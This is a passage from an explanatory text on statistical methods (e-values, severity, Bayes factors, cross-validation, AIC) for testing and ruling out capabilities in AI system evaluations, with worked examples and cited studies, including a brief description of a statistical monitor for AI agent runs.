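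Evaluators who don't want to assume a single rate can average the power over several plausible ones. The average is 73% with uniform weights on all rates, 33% with the Beta(1, 4) weights that the evaluators drew from comparable AI systems, and almost 100% with Beta(18, 2) weights. These weights are a prior, and the average power is the probability of three or more successes under that prior, which is the marginal likelihood summed over the rejection region.

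A bad prior does less harm here than in a Bayes factor. It leads evaluators to run too many attempts or too few, but the limit on false rejections still holds. The harm comes when the test doesn't reject, because a non-rejection is reassuring only if the test had a good chance of detecting a capability large enough to worry about. The evaluators have to specify how large that is.

### The likelihood principle

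Many Bayesians consider a test's dependence on the stopping rule a mistake in itself. They accept the **likelihood principle**, which says that two data sets with proportional likelihood functions carry the same evidence about the parameter. The same sequence of tosses has the same likelihood whether the plan was to toss the coin eight times or to wait for five heads in a row, so by this principle the two plans should give the same p-value.

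A story by the statistician John Pratt, which Chugg and colleagues retell, illustrates the objection. An engineer measures some voltages, all below 10, with a meter that reads no higher than 10. A statistician says the p-value needs correcting because the meter would have cut off any higher reading. The engineer replies that she would have switched to a second meter, so the statistician withdraws the correction. When she finds that the second meter was broken that day, the statistician reinstates the correction, although the readings have not changed.

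A Bayes factor obeys the principle if the analyst chose its prior without regard to the sampling plan. Chugg and colleagues note that rules for default priors, such as Jeffreys's, can give different priors for different stopping rules, so Bayes factors that use them can still depend partly on the sampling plan.

Frequentists usually answer that readers need to know the plan because it affects how often the method gives misleading results. This is persuasive when the person who decides when to stop also has an interest in the result, as when a company tests its own AI system, but much less persuasive for the broken voltmeter.

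### Large samples and falling significance levels

The other common objection to significance tests is that, with large samples, they can reject the null hypothesis over very small differences. With about 300,000 attempts, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis that the rate is at most 5% when the true rate is 5.1%, a difference that hardly anyone would act on. The Jeffreys–Lindley result is the sharpest form of this problem, because the test rejects the null at the 5% level while the Bayes factor favours it.

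One reply is to lower the level as the sample grows. The analyst can do this by weighing the two kinds of error. Let a false rejection cost a and a missed capability cost b, and suppose the analyst wants to minimise

a × (probability of a false rejection) + b × (1 − average power).

Suppose a test is chosen to minimize a times the probability of a type I error plus b times the probability of a type II error, averaging the latter over the prior under the alternative. Adding a result to the rejection region increases this sum by a times the result's probability under the null and reduces it by b times its marginal likelihood under the alternative. The region should therefore contain exactly the results whose Bayes factor BF10 exceeds a/b. For example, take the null hypothesis that a success rate is exactly 5%, with equal weights and a uniform prior on the rate under the alternative. With ten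 attempts, the test rejects the null at two or more successes, and its significance level is 8.6%. With 100 attempts, it rejects at 11 or more successes or at none, and its level is about 1.7%.

This answers the objection by turning the test into a threshold on a Bayes factor. An analyst who instead lowers the significance level by some convention avoids writing down a prior, but how fast the level falls then affects the result as the prior's width would.

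### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives a different reply, keeping the error probabilities but changing how analysts use them. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) address the old confusion over how pre-data error probabilities should bear on inference once the data are in. Rubin (2025) explains Mayo's criterion: a test that a hypothesis has passed is severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it, or done less well, had it been false.

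Three successes in ten trials severely support the claim that the true rate is above some value r if a rate of r would very likely have produced fewer than three successes.

| Claim | Severity |
|---|---|
| Rate above 5% | 98.8% |
| Rate above 10% | 93% |
| Rate above 20% | 68% |
| Rate above 30% | 38% |

So the data are good evidence that the rate is above 10% but poor evidence that it is above 30%. The p-value of 0.012 doesn't reflect this difference.

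With a large sample, the same calculation lets the analyst reject the null and still report that the excess is tiny. About 550 successes in 10,000 attempts give nearly the same p-value as three in ten, but the claim that the rate is above 5.1% has a severity of 96%, while the claim that it is above 6% has a severity of only 2%.

Severity also guards against false reassurance. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) quotes Mayo's principle that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had little chance of finding its flaws. For example, one success in ten trials doesn't reject the hypothesis that the success rate is at most 5%. Yet even the weaker claim that the rate is below 20% has a severity of only 62%, because a system with a 20% rate would produce two or more successes 62% of the time.

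The severity values in the table above equal the posterior probabilities of the same claims under an improper Beta(0, 1) prior. Mayo doesn't interpret them as probabilities of hypotheses, but an analyst who uses them to judge which rates the data support will reach much the same view as a Bayesian who estimates the rate with a weak prior. Severity therefore works well for estimation, but it doesn't compare a point null with an alternative, which is where prior sensitivity causes problems.

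Severity has other limits. Rubin argues that unplanned deviations reduce it by an unknown amount, because it depends on the whole procedure. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that severity doesn't converge as data accumulate unless its threshold changes with the sample size, so here too someone must decide how fast to tighten the threshold. In *Many Perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Robert complains that Mayo's examples have one or two parameters and nearly always a normal distribution, and says he has no idea how the principle would apply to more complex models.

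### E-values and betting

An **e-value** is a non-negative number calculated from the data, with an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2024) explains it as a bet. A ticket costs one dollar and pays the e-value in dollars once the data are in. If the null is true, buying a ticket makes no profit on average. A payout of $20 would be unlikely under the null, so it is evidence that the null is false.

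A Bayes factor against a point null always meets this definition. Write p₀(x) for the probability of result x under the null and m₁(x) for its marginal likelihood under the alternative. Then, under the null,

expected BF10 = Σ p₀(x) × m₁(x)/p₀(x) = Σ m₁(x) = 1,

20 × P(BF10 ≥ 20) ≤ expected BF10 = 1, so P(BF10 ≥ 20) ≤ 5%.

The first line holds because p₀ cancels and any proper prior's predictive probabilities add up to 1. The second is Markov's inequality. A ticket that paid $20 or more over 5% of the time would be worth more than $1 on average. Both lines hold for any proper prior that the analyst fixes before seeing the data.

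Three successes have a probability of 1.05% under the null and, with the uniform prior, an e-value of 8.7. Their product is 1/11. Four successes have a probability of 0.096% and an e-value of 94, and the product is again 1/11. The null probability cancels in this way for each of the eleven possible counts, so each contributes 1/11 and the total is 1.

The reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value, though usually a conservative one, but the reciprocal of an ordinary p-value is not an e-value. For three successes in ten trials, the p-value is 0.0115 and its reciprocal is 87, whereas no bet on a single success rate could have paid more than about 25. Ramdas and Wang compare a p-value to the best bet someone could have picked in hindsight. An analyst can convert p into an e-value with the formula ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and chosen in advance. This is the same curve that gave the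 bound on Bayes factors from p-values. With ξ = ½, the p-value of 0.0115 becomes an e-value of 4.7.

### Why testing may stop at any moment

Evaluators can treat each attempt as a separate bet and reinvest their winnings. In a bet on a 30% success rate against a null of 5%, a success multiplies their money by 0.30/0.05 = 6 and a failure multiplies it by 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74. Under the null, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × (0.70/0.95) = 1, so each bet leaves their expected money unchanged, whatever the earlier results.

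Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and quits the first time they hold $20. If they had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, they would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a game where no bet is favourable. The probability under the null that the running e-value ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, for any number of attempts and any stopping rule. This result is called Ville's inequality. For the 30% bet, the chance under the null of reaching 20 within the first ten attempts is 1.6%.

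Evaluators with an e-value of 8.7 after ten attempts can therefore continue testing. With the uniform bet, a success on the eleventh attempt would raise the e-value to 58 and a failure would lower it to 6.1. They may also change the bet for later attempts. Grünwald and colleagues describe a first study that ends with an e-value of 18, after which the researchers choose the size of the next study and a new prior based on the first. The product of the two studies' e-values is also an e-value. Another group may continue the work with its own prior. The only requirements are that each bet is chosen before its data are seen and that nobody uses the same data twice.

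Ramdas and Wang add that this doesn't protect against someone who deletes the first few failures or reports only the best of several batches. The evaluators can stop at any time, but they must count every result up to that point.

A subjective Bayes factor also keeps its meaning under any stopping rule. E-values add a limit on the error rate that holds even for people who reject the prior. Chugg and colleagues find that e-values satisfy a loose form of the likelihood principle, since each is at most a likelihood ratio against any given member of the null. Only some e-values satisfy the strict form.

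### What still depends on the prior

The table shows four bets against a rate of 5%. The last three columns give the number of successes in ten trials needed for the e-value to reach 20, and the probability of getting at least that many at true rates of 5% and 30%.

| Bet | E-value for 3 of 10 | Successes needed | Probability at 5% | Probability at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 30% | 25 | 3 | 1.2% | 62% |
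| Rate of 20% | 19 | 4 | 0.10% | 35% |
| Uniform | 8.7 | 4 | 0.10% | 35% |
| Rate of 80% | 0.08 | 5 | 0.006% | 15% |

Every bet in the table is valid, but only the bet on 30% reaches the threshold of 20. Its e-value is about 340 times that of the bet on 80%. Each e-value equals a Bayes factor, so it is exactly as sensitive to the prior as that Bayes factor is.

With e-values, a poor prior can't make false alarms too frequent, but it can make the test miss a real capability, which is the more dangerous error when evaluators are looking for one. If an AI system's true rate were 30%, the test based on the 80% bet would miss the capability 85% of the time. The definition of an e-value doesn't limit this miss rate.

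More data may not help either. If the true rate is 30%, the 80% bet loses about 23% of its value per attempt on average. After 30 successes in 100 attempts, its e-value would be about 6 × 10⁻¹², even though the null is false. The uniform bet would give an e-value of about 13 trillion on the same data. In the long run, the 80% bet's e-value shrinks toward zero at any true rate below 36%, because 5% then describes the data better than 80% does.

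This is also why a small e-value isn't evidence for the null. Chugg and colleagues point out that a bet that always pays one dollar is valid but can never provide evidence. An e-value of 0.08 means only that the results are more probable under 5% than under 80%, as with the Beta(18, 2) prior.

The evaluators also cannot look at three successes in ten and then claim they had bet on 30%. If they always chose the best bet in hindsight, the expected value under the null would be 4.7 instead of 1, and the guarantee at a threshold of 20 would weaken from 5% to 23%. They can hedge in advance, because an average of e-values is an e-value. Half a dollar on 30% and half on 80% pays $12.80. They can also hold back part of the stake, as *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) recommends when many of the nulls are probably true. Betting only half of a dollar guarantees that they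 keep at least 50 cents.

### Choosing the bet

An ordinary significance test maximises power. Viewed as a bet against the null hypothesis, it pays 1/α times the stake if the analyst rejects and nothing otherwise. This is a poor bet for an analyst who might collect more data, because a failure to reject leaves nothing to bet on later results.

Grünwald and colleagues instead choose the bet that maximises the expected *logarithm* of the e-value under the alternative, which they call growth-rate optimal, or GRO. The logarithm is the natural scale because successive e-values multiply, so their logarithms add, and the average logarithm determines how fast the money grows over many bets. Maximising the expected logarithm also rules out bets that might end at zero under the alternative.

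If the alternative is a single success rate, the GRO bet is the likelihood ratio for that rate. Its expected growth per attempt, which *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) derives, is

μ ln(μ/μ₀) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ₀)),

where μ is the alternative rate and μ₀ the null rate. For 30% against 5% this is 0.32, so an e-value of 20 takes roughly nine attempts. For 20% it takes about 21, and for 10% about 145. If the analyst has a prior over rates, the GRO bet is the Bayes factor with that prior. The criterion thus tells analysts how to bet on what they believe, and leaves the beliefs to them.

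An analyst without a prior can choose the bet that maximises growth in the worst case. If only rates of at least 20% would matter in practice, the worst case is 20%, and the best bet puts all its weight on that rate. This gives an e-value of 19 for the ten attempts. The choice of prior becomes a judgement about the smallest capability worth detecting, which evaluators may find easier to defend.

Without a smallest relevant rate, the worst case is a rate barely above 5%. The best bet is then to keep the dollar, so the e-value is always 1. Grünwald and colleagues instead compare each bet with the one that somebody who knew the true rate would make, and choose the bet whose largest shortfall is smallest. Against a point null, this leads in large samples to Jeffreys's prior on a suitably restricted range. Trying to find a bet that needs no prior therefore leads to a standard default prior, which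 gave 6.2 for the ten attempts.

The choice of prior also determines how strict the test is. For a normal mean with a unit-information prior, Grünwald and colleagues' formula gives an e-value of 20 at a z of 3.3 with 100 observations and at a z of 3.9 with 10,000. An ordinary two-sided test rejects at 1.96. The significance level of the e-value test falls as the sample size grows, as the reply to the large-sample objection required, but the test needs far more data to reject. An early version of their paper, *Safe Testing* (2019), found that with ten people in each of two groups, the e-value test needed a difference of about 50 percentage points for 80% power. Fisher's exact test, the standard alternative, reached that power over a wider range of differences, but it doesn't allow optional continuation.

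### Composite nulls

The two-line proof works because a point null contains only one distribution. Most null hypotheses used in practice contain many, and an e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 under each of them.

"At most 5%" is already such a null. A bet on any single rate above 5% remains valid, since lower true rates only make successes rarer. The uniform bet is not valid, because it also bets on rates below 5%. After 200 failures in a row, its e-value would be 142, which is strong evidence against a rate of exactly 5% but would be absurd as evidence against "at most 5%". Restricting the uniform prior to rates above 5% makes the bet valid and gives an e-value of 9.1 for the ten attempts.

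Comparing two groups is harder because the null specifies only that their success rates are equal, not what the common rate is. Suppose each group makes ten attempts, and the analyst uses uniform priors for the common rate under the null and for both rates under the alternative. If the common rate is 50%, the expected Bayes factor is 1.6, so at a threshold of 20 the guaranteed limit on the false positive rate rises from 5% to 8%. The expected value is 1 only on average over the null's prior, so the 5% limit isn't guaranteed for someone who disputes that prior.

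Grünwald and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every prior on the alternative has a matching prior on the null that restores the bound. The matching prior is chosen to bring the null's predictions as close as possible to the alternative's, and it doesn't have to represent anyone's beliefs. In the two-group case with one specific alternative, such as rates of 10% and 50%, it puts all its weight on the average, 30%. In other cases, it may have to be found by numerical search.

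The solution is neater for the t-test, whose null contains every possible noise level σ. The matching prior, which Jeffreys used, is the improper 1/σ in both models. Robert saw no justification for treating its arbitrary constant as the same in both, but the bound on false rejections holds at every noise level, and this justifies using the same constant whether or not one believes the prior.

A more general method, universal inference, divides the probability the alternative predicted for the data by the highest probability that any distribution in the null gives them. This works for almost any null and needs no prior on it. But the e-values are small, because the null is fitted after the data are seen and the alternative isn't. Chugg and colleagues note that when the alternative is a single distribution, the GRO e-value is never smaller than the one from universal inference and is sometimes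 larger.

### Uses in evaluating AI systems

E-values suit evaluations where each attempt is expensive or where testers decide what to try next as they go. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies them to audits that look for groups of cases on which an AI system performs badly. The auditors don't have to specify the groups or the sampling order in advance. A p-value would be hard to justify here, because nobody could say what the auditors would have examined if the early results had been different. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how long different betting methods take on average to reach a stopping point in five simulated settings.

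*E-valuator* (Sadhuka et al., 2025) uses the same idea to monitor an AI agent while it works. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the method, a second model scores the agent's progress after each step. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. The e-value is the probability of the scores so far among failed runs, divided by their probability among successful runs. The monitor raises an alarm when the e-value reaches 1/α. At α = 5%, at most one successful run in 20 would set off an alarm at any point in the run.

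That guarantee assumes both probabilities are known. In practice, they have to be estimated from a calibration sample of earlier runs, so the guarantee is no longer exact and holds only with high probability over that sample. If the agent later meets tasks unlike those in the sample, the null's probabilities are wrong and the two-line proof no longer applies.

A Bayesian analysis can also use earlier results to choose what to test next. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt's success rate a beta prior and run whichever prompt should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. On two agent benchmarks, they needed 43–44% fewer runs to estimate how many prompts exceeded a chosen success rate than if they had run every prompt equally often. The method saved little on a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests,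 because almost all the prompts gave similar results. They point out that the posterior remains valid when earlier results determine the next prompt, whereas the frequentist intervals they discuss assume a sample size fixed in advance.

A posterior describes the success rates given the priors, while an e-value limits false alarms whatever priors are chosen. An evaluator who has to convince a sceptical outsider that an AI system is more capable than its developer claims therefore has good reason to use an e-value. To show that a capability is absent, an evaluator would need to make the dangerous success rate the null hypothesis and bet against it.

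## Comparing models by predictive accuracy

Another way to compare statistical models is to fit each one to data and then estimate how well it would predict new data. Once a model has been fitted, the width of a diffuse prior usually makes little difference to its predictions. AIC, leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC all take this approach. They are much less sensitive to the prior than a Bayes factor is, but they answer a different question, and small samples leave the answer very uncertain. (Figures in this section without a named source are original calculations.)

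### What the three methods estimate

All three estimate the average log probability that a fitted model would give to new data from the same source. A model's fit to the old data overstates this because fitting adjusts the parameters to those data.

**AIC**, which Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973, subtracts a fixed amount for each parameter. Take n measurements from a normal distribution with an unknown mean. The sample mean fits those measurements better than the true mean does, by ½ on average in log likelihood. It predicts n new measurements worse than the true mean does, also by ½ on average. The fit is therefore too optimistic by 1, and in large samples roughly the same holds for every parameter. So the analyst finds the best-fit log likelihood, subtracts the number of parameters k, and by convention multiplies by −2:

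AIC = −2 ln L(θ̂) + 2k.

Lower values are better. BIC has the same form, with ln n in place of the 2.

**Leave-one-out cross-validation** estimates the same quantity without counting parameters:

1. Remove one observation and compute the posterior from the rest.
2. Use that posterior to predict the removed observation, and record the log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.
3. Repeat for every observation and add up the results.

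Refitting a complicated model n times is slow, so analysts usually approximate the result by reweighting draws from a single fit.

**WAIC**, the widely applicable information criterion, also needs only one fit:

1. Draw parameter values from the posterior given all the data.
2. For each observation, average its probability over the draws and take the logarithm. Add these up.
3. For each observation, compute how much its log probability varies across the draws. The sum of these variances is the penalty.
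4. Subtract the penalty from the total in step 2.

In large samples, the three methods often agree closely. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, cite a 1977 proof by Stone that leave-one-out cross-validation and AIC are asymptotically equivalent. *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* recommends leave-one-out over Bayes factors for finding the model that best approximates the truth, with WAIC as a complement for large data sets.

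### Where the prior enters

A marginal likelihood is a product of successive predictions, as the attempt-by-attempt calculation of the 8.7 showed, so its logarithm is a sum of one-step-ahead scores:

ln p(y₁, …, yₙ) = ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂ | y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The first score comes from the prior alone, and the next few come from a posterior that the prior still dominates. If the prior is very diffuse, these early predictions are poor, and their scores stay in the total however good the later predictions are. Leave-one-out cross-validation makes every prediction from n − 1 observations, so it has no early terms.

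Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, make the connection exact. Hold out p of the n observations, train on the others, and average the log score per held-out observation over every possible choice of the p. Call this average S(p). Then

ln p(y₁, …, yₙ) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n).

The proof works because the marginal likelihood is the same for every ordering of the data. If we average the sequential sum over all orderings, the term for an observation predicted from n − p others becomes S(p). Leave-one-out cross-validation uses only S(1), multiplied by n, while the last term, S(n), involves no training data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) restates the result as cross-validation in which the number of held-out observations is chosen uniformly at random.

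Someone can probably accept cross-validation without accepting Bayes factors, because the marginal likelihood gives predictions from no data the same weight as predictions from nearly all of it, and few people want a score that does that. Fong and Holmes suggest dropping the terms with the least training data, for example those that use less than 10% or 50% of the observations. They simulated 100 observations from a straight line and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. The marginal likelihood favoured the line over the constant by about 13 to 1 when the prior variance of the slope was 1, but favoured the constant by about 7 to 1 when the variance was 10,000. The score that left out terms using less than 10% of the data favoured the line in both cases and barely changed.

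That shortened score has the same form as the geometric intrinsic Bayes factor. The analyst again decides how much data to use for training.

### The ten attempts again

For three successes in ten, leave-one-out cross-validation takes only a few lines. With a uniform prior, removing a success leaves two successes in nine attempts, so the model predicts a success with probability (2 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 3/11. Removing a failure leaves six failures in nine, which gives a failure probability 7/11. The scores are

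free rate: 3 ln(3/11) + 7 ln(7/11) = −7.06,

fixed 5% rate: 3 ln 0.05 + 7 ln 0.95 = −9.35.

The free rate is ahead by 2.3. The table compares this result with those of the other methods on the same logarithmic scale, where positive numbers favour the free rate.

| Score | Uniform prior | Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Log Bayes factor | 2.2 | −1.5 |
| Half the AIC difference | 2.2 | 2.2 |
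| Leave-one-out difference | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| WAIC difference | 2.3 | 2.0 |

Changing the prior moves the Bayes factor from 8.7 in favour of the free rate to about 4.5 against it. The leave-one-out difference falls by only 0.3. AIC uses the best-fitting rate and does not depend on the prior.

In Fong and Holmes's sum, most of the change in the Bayes factor comes from early predictions. The log marginal likelihood of the free-rate model is 3.7 lower under the Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior than under the uniform prior. Predictions made after one, two or three attempts account for 2.8 of this drop, and predictions made after nine attempts account for 0.03. The prediction from the prior alone contributes nothing, because both priors give the first attempt a 50% chance of success. But after a single failure, the Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior gives the next attempt a 1% chance of success, compared with 33% under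 the uniform prior.

Leave-one-out cross-validation uses only posteriors, so it works even with the improper Haldane prior. The difference is again 2.0. The difference is just as stable for a normal mean. With 100 observations, a sample variance of 1 and z = 2.5, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 changes BF10 from 2.2 to 0.23, but the leave-one-out difference stays at 2.1.

This robustness depends on the training data being informative. Suppose the AI system had succeeded only once. Removing that success leaves nine failures, so the prior largely determines the predicted probability of a success. The difference would favour the fixed rate by 0.7 with the uniform prior and by 4.4 with Beta(0.01, 0.01). Cross-validation can therefore be quite sensitive to the prior when successes are rare, as they often are in tests of dangerous capabilities.

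### How uncertain is the difference?

The leave-one-out difference is an estimate, so it has a standard error. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two models' scores on observation i, and let d̄ be the average of these differences. The usual formula is

SE = √[ n/(n − 1) × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² ].

Each success contributes 1.70 in favour of the free rate, and each failure contributes 0.40 against it. The total difference is 2.3 in favour of the free rate, with a standard error of 3.2. A normal approximation gives the free rate a 76% chance of predicting better, so by this measure ten attempts are too few to choose between the models.

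This can happen even though three successes would be quite surprising at a rate of 5%, because the models are compared on their predictions. After all ten attempts, the free-rate model predicts success with probability one third, which is probably not exactly right either. It will predict further attempts better than the fixed 5% model only if the true rate is above about 16%, and ten attempts don't clearly rule out a lower rate.

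The standard error also doesn't rely on either model's assumptions about how the data vary, so a comparison based on it requires more data to be conclusive. With 15 successes in 50 attempts, the difference would be 15.2 with a standard error of 6.9, or 2.2 standard errors. The Bayes factor with a uniform prior would be about 1.7 million.

Even a standard error of 3.2 may be too small. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues explain in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) that the individual scores aren't independent, because each observation helps to train the model that predicts the others. No estimator of the variance is unbiased in general. They simulated 2,000 data sets for each of several sample sizes between 16 and 1,024, and compared two regression models that differed by one predictor. The standard error was usually too small when there were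 few observations or the models made similar predictions. The Bayesian bootstrap, a more elaborate method, was no better in practice.

When the extra predictor had no effect, the estimated difference and the true one were negatively correlated, so the larger model tended to look best on the data sets where it predicted worst. The distribution of the errors also stayed skewed however large the sample was. But with 128 observations and a moderate effect, the normal approximation worked well. These results are for regression, so they don't show how far off the 3.2 is, but an evaluation with ten attempts is smaller than any data set in the simulations.

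Sivula and colleagues don't think the first problem is serious in practice, because an analyst who chooses between two models with similar predictions loses little by choosing the wrong one. Small samples are more of a concern for an evaluator, because the models' predictions can differ a lot even when there are too few data to show which are better.

### Choices inside the penalties

AIC has no prior in its formula, but its penalty implies a standard of evidence. Adding one parameter for a normal mean raises the best-fit log likelihood by z²/2, and AIC favours the larger model if this exceeds 1. That happens when |z| exceeds 1.41, so AIC amounts to a significance test at the 16% level. The level is the same for every sample size, so if the null is true, AIC will select the unnecessary parameter about one time in six, even with a million observations.

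BF10 equals 1 at AIC's threshold of z = 1.41 if the prior is normal, centred on zero, and has a standard deviation of about two standard errors. This standard deviation is 0.2σ for 100 observations and 0.02σ for 10,000. AIC therefore behaves roughly like a Bayes factor whose prior gets narrower as data accumulate, whereas the prior implied by BIC stays the same.

Gronau and Wagenmakers also quote a result from O'Hagan and Forster's textbook, that AIC corresponds to a Bayes factor that uses one fifth of the data for training and the rest for comparison. The fractional Bayes factor from earlier confirms this, since its neutral point matches AIC's only when b is 0.20. Gronau and Wagenmakers say it isn't clear why a fifth should be the right share.

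An analyst who takes the standard error into account sets a much higher threshold for choosing the larger model. For a normal mean in a large sample, the leave-one-out difference is about z²/2 − 1 and its standard error is about |z|. Choosing the model with the higher score again gives the 16% level. Requiring the larger model to lead by two standard errors means |z| must exceed 4.4, a level of about 0.001%. The rule for acting on the scores therefore matters at least as much as the penalty.

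**Minimum description length**, which Jorma Rissanen developed, chooses the model that gives the shortest encoding of the data. More probable data get shorter codes, so this also compares how probable the data are under each model. One version, **normalised maximum likelihood**, avoids a prior by taking the probability of each possible data set at its own best-fitting parameter value. These probabilities add up to more than 1, so the analyst divides each one by their total.

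Ten attempts have eleven possible success counts, and the best-fit probabilities of those counts add up to 4.66. Three successes have a best-fit probability of 26.7%, which becomes 5.7% when divided by 4.66. Under a fixed rate of 5%, the probability of three successes is 1.05%, so the result favours the free rate by 5.5 to 1. This calculation uses no prior, and its ratio is close to the 6.2 to 1 from the Jeffreys prior.

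A normal mean is a harder case because the penalty is infinite. The best-fit density of the sample mean is the same wherever the sample mean falls, so its total over the whole line is infinite. The analyst can limit the sample mean to a range of width W, which makes the total W√n/(σ√(2π)), exactly the inverse of the Occam factor for a uniform prior of width W. A weighting function over the possible means also makes the total finite, but this function acts as a prior, and the analyst must choose its width too.

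Cross-validation requires choosing what to leave out. If an AI system makes ten attempts at each of 230 tasks, leaving out single attempts tests how well a statistical model predicts further attempts at familiar tasks, while leaving out whole tasks tests how well it predicts attempts at new ones, which is usually what evaluators care about. The two choices can lead to different conclusions from the same results.

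The logarithmic score can also mislead when it is used to compare a discrete model with a continuous one. Yao and Gelman describe a measuring device that returns 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The true model gets an average log score of −0.33, while a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.3 gets −0.27, which is better. The normal distribution's score comes from a density, which can exceed 1 and depends on the unit of measurement, so it isn't comparable with a score computed from probabilities.

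### Does it matter that cross-validation never settles?

Leave-one-out cross-validation approaches AIC as the sample grows, so it too can choose a model with an unnecessary parameter, however large the sample. Gronau and Wagenmakers consider this a serious defect and illustrate it with data that fit a simple law perfectly.

In their first example, the law is that every observation is a success, and the alternative is an unknown success rate with a uniform prior. After n successes in a row, the Bayes factor for the law is n + 1, so it grows from 11 after ten to 1,001 after a thousand. Over the same range, the leave-one-out difference, converted to the same scale, rises only from 2.6 to 2.7, and it never exceeds e, or about 2.72. It stays this small because the alternative is fitted to the other successes before it predicts each one, so its predictions approach the law's. Its disadvantage per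 observation shrinks about as fast as the number of observations grows.

The limit also depends on the prior. For a Beta(a, b) prior it is eᵇ, which is 148 for Beta(1, 5) and 1.65 for the Jeffreys prior. With the Jeffreys prior, each additional success weakens the support for the law. In the other two examples, which test a rate of exactly 50% and a normal mean of exactly zero, the limit is e for every prior in the families considered.

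In *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018) reply that this property is well known and mostly unimportant. As data accumulate, the larger model's posterior concentrates on the value that the simple model fixes, so the two models end up making the same predictions. They see little difference between reporting that the rate is 50% and reporting that it is unknown but very close to 50%. They also reject the assumption that one of the candidate models is true, which they think almost never holds in real life.

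They also object to reducing the comparison to a single number. They say an analyst should look at the standard error and at the differences for individual observations, and should average the models or keep the larger one if neither is clearly better. They concede that cross-validation is bad at choosing between models with small differences, a drawback they accept in return for not having to trust any model. If the analyst wants weights for the models, they recommend stacking, which picks the weights whose combined predictions have the best leave-one-out score.

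*Rejoinder* (Gronau and Wagenmakers, 2019) criticizes stacking with two examples. Stacking gives the all-successes law a weight of 1 after any number of successes, so two white swans would be enough to establish that all swans are white. The second example divides the possible success rates into three ranges, below 25%, from 25% to 75%, and above 75%, and supposes that half of 20 attempts succeed. Bayes' theorem gives the middle range a probability of 99%. Stacking gives it a weight of zero and splits the weight between the outer two, because one predicts too few successes and the other too many, and a mixture of them scores slightly better. The mixture predicts the next attempt sensibly, but its weights are useless as evidence about the rate.

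Predictive methods also address the complaint that Bayesian model comparison is sensitive to priors. Cross-validation makes its predictions from posteriors. A prior may itself be a posterior from earlier data, but not if it is wide only by convention.

Much of the disagreement is about what the comparison is for. Gronau and Wagenmakers want to test psychological theories, some of which say that an effect is exactly zero, so they need a method that can accumulate evidence for such a theory. Vehtari and colleagues want reliable predictions, for which a tiny effect and no effect are nearly the same. For evaluators, 5% is usually only a cutoff, so it matters little if cross-validation can't confirm a rate of exactly 5%. It would matter more if they wanted evidence that an AI system never succeeds, because with a uniform prior, cross-validation would favor a rate of zero by only 2.7 to 1 even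 after a thousand failures in a row.

According to the rejoinder, another commentary, by Shiffrin and Chandramouli, shows that the inconsistency disappears if the hypotheses are changed so that the null is an interval and the alternative excludes it. For example, the null could be "at most 5%" and the alternative "above 5%".

### When the marginal likelihood picks the worse predictor

Machine learning researchers often use the marginal likelihood to choose a neural network's design, expecting the design with the highest value to predict new data best. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) dispute this expectation in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, arguing that the marginal likelihood evaluates the prior, whereas generalisation depends on how well the posterior predicts new data.

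In their main example, Lotfi and colleagues compare two priors. One is diffuse but includes some excellent solutions that a few observations are enough to identify. The other is concentrated on only moderately good solutions. The diffuse prior has the lower marginal likelihood because its first few predictions are poor, yet it predicts better after training. They also report that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with generalisation across neural network designs.

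Defenders of the marginal likelihood don't regard its prior sensitivity as a defect. When physicists compared explanations of the irregularities in Mercury's orbit, general relativity deserved credit for a precise prediction that could easily have been wrong. An alternative that could be adjusted to fit many other orbits deserved less, even if it could also fit the real one. Comparing marginal likelihoods can also reveal constraints that cross-validation tends to miss, such as the number of dimensions in which noisy data really vary.

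For choosing between trained models, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores only the later predictions in the sequential sum. In their experiments, it tracked generalisation better than the full marginal likelihood. They call it a partial remedy. It is closely related to Fong and Holmes's shortened score.

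## Ruling out a capability after no successes or very few

Evaluators who test for a dangerous capability usually hope that the AI system will fail every attempt. They can then make a rule-out claim, which states that the system's success rate on the task lies below some threshold. Suppose all ten attempts at the simulated attack had failed. The observed rate would be zero, but a system with a true rate of 5% fails ten times in a row 60% of the time, so the evaluators couldn't conclude that the true rate is close to zero. With so little information in the data, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior or on the choice of null hypothesis. (Figures in this section without a named source are original calculations.)

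### Upper bounds after ten failures

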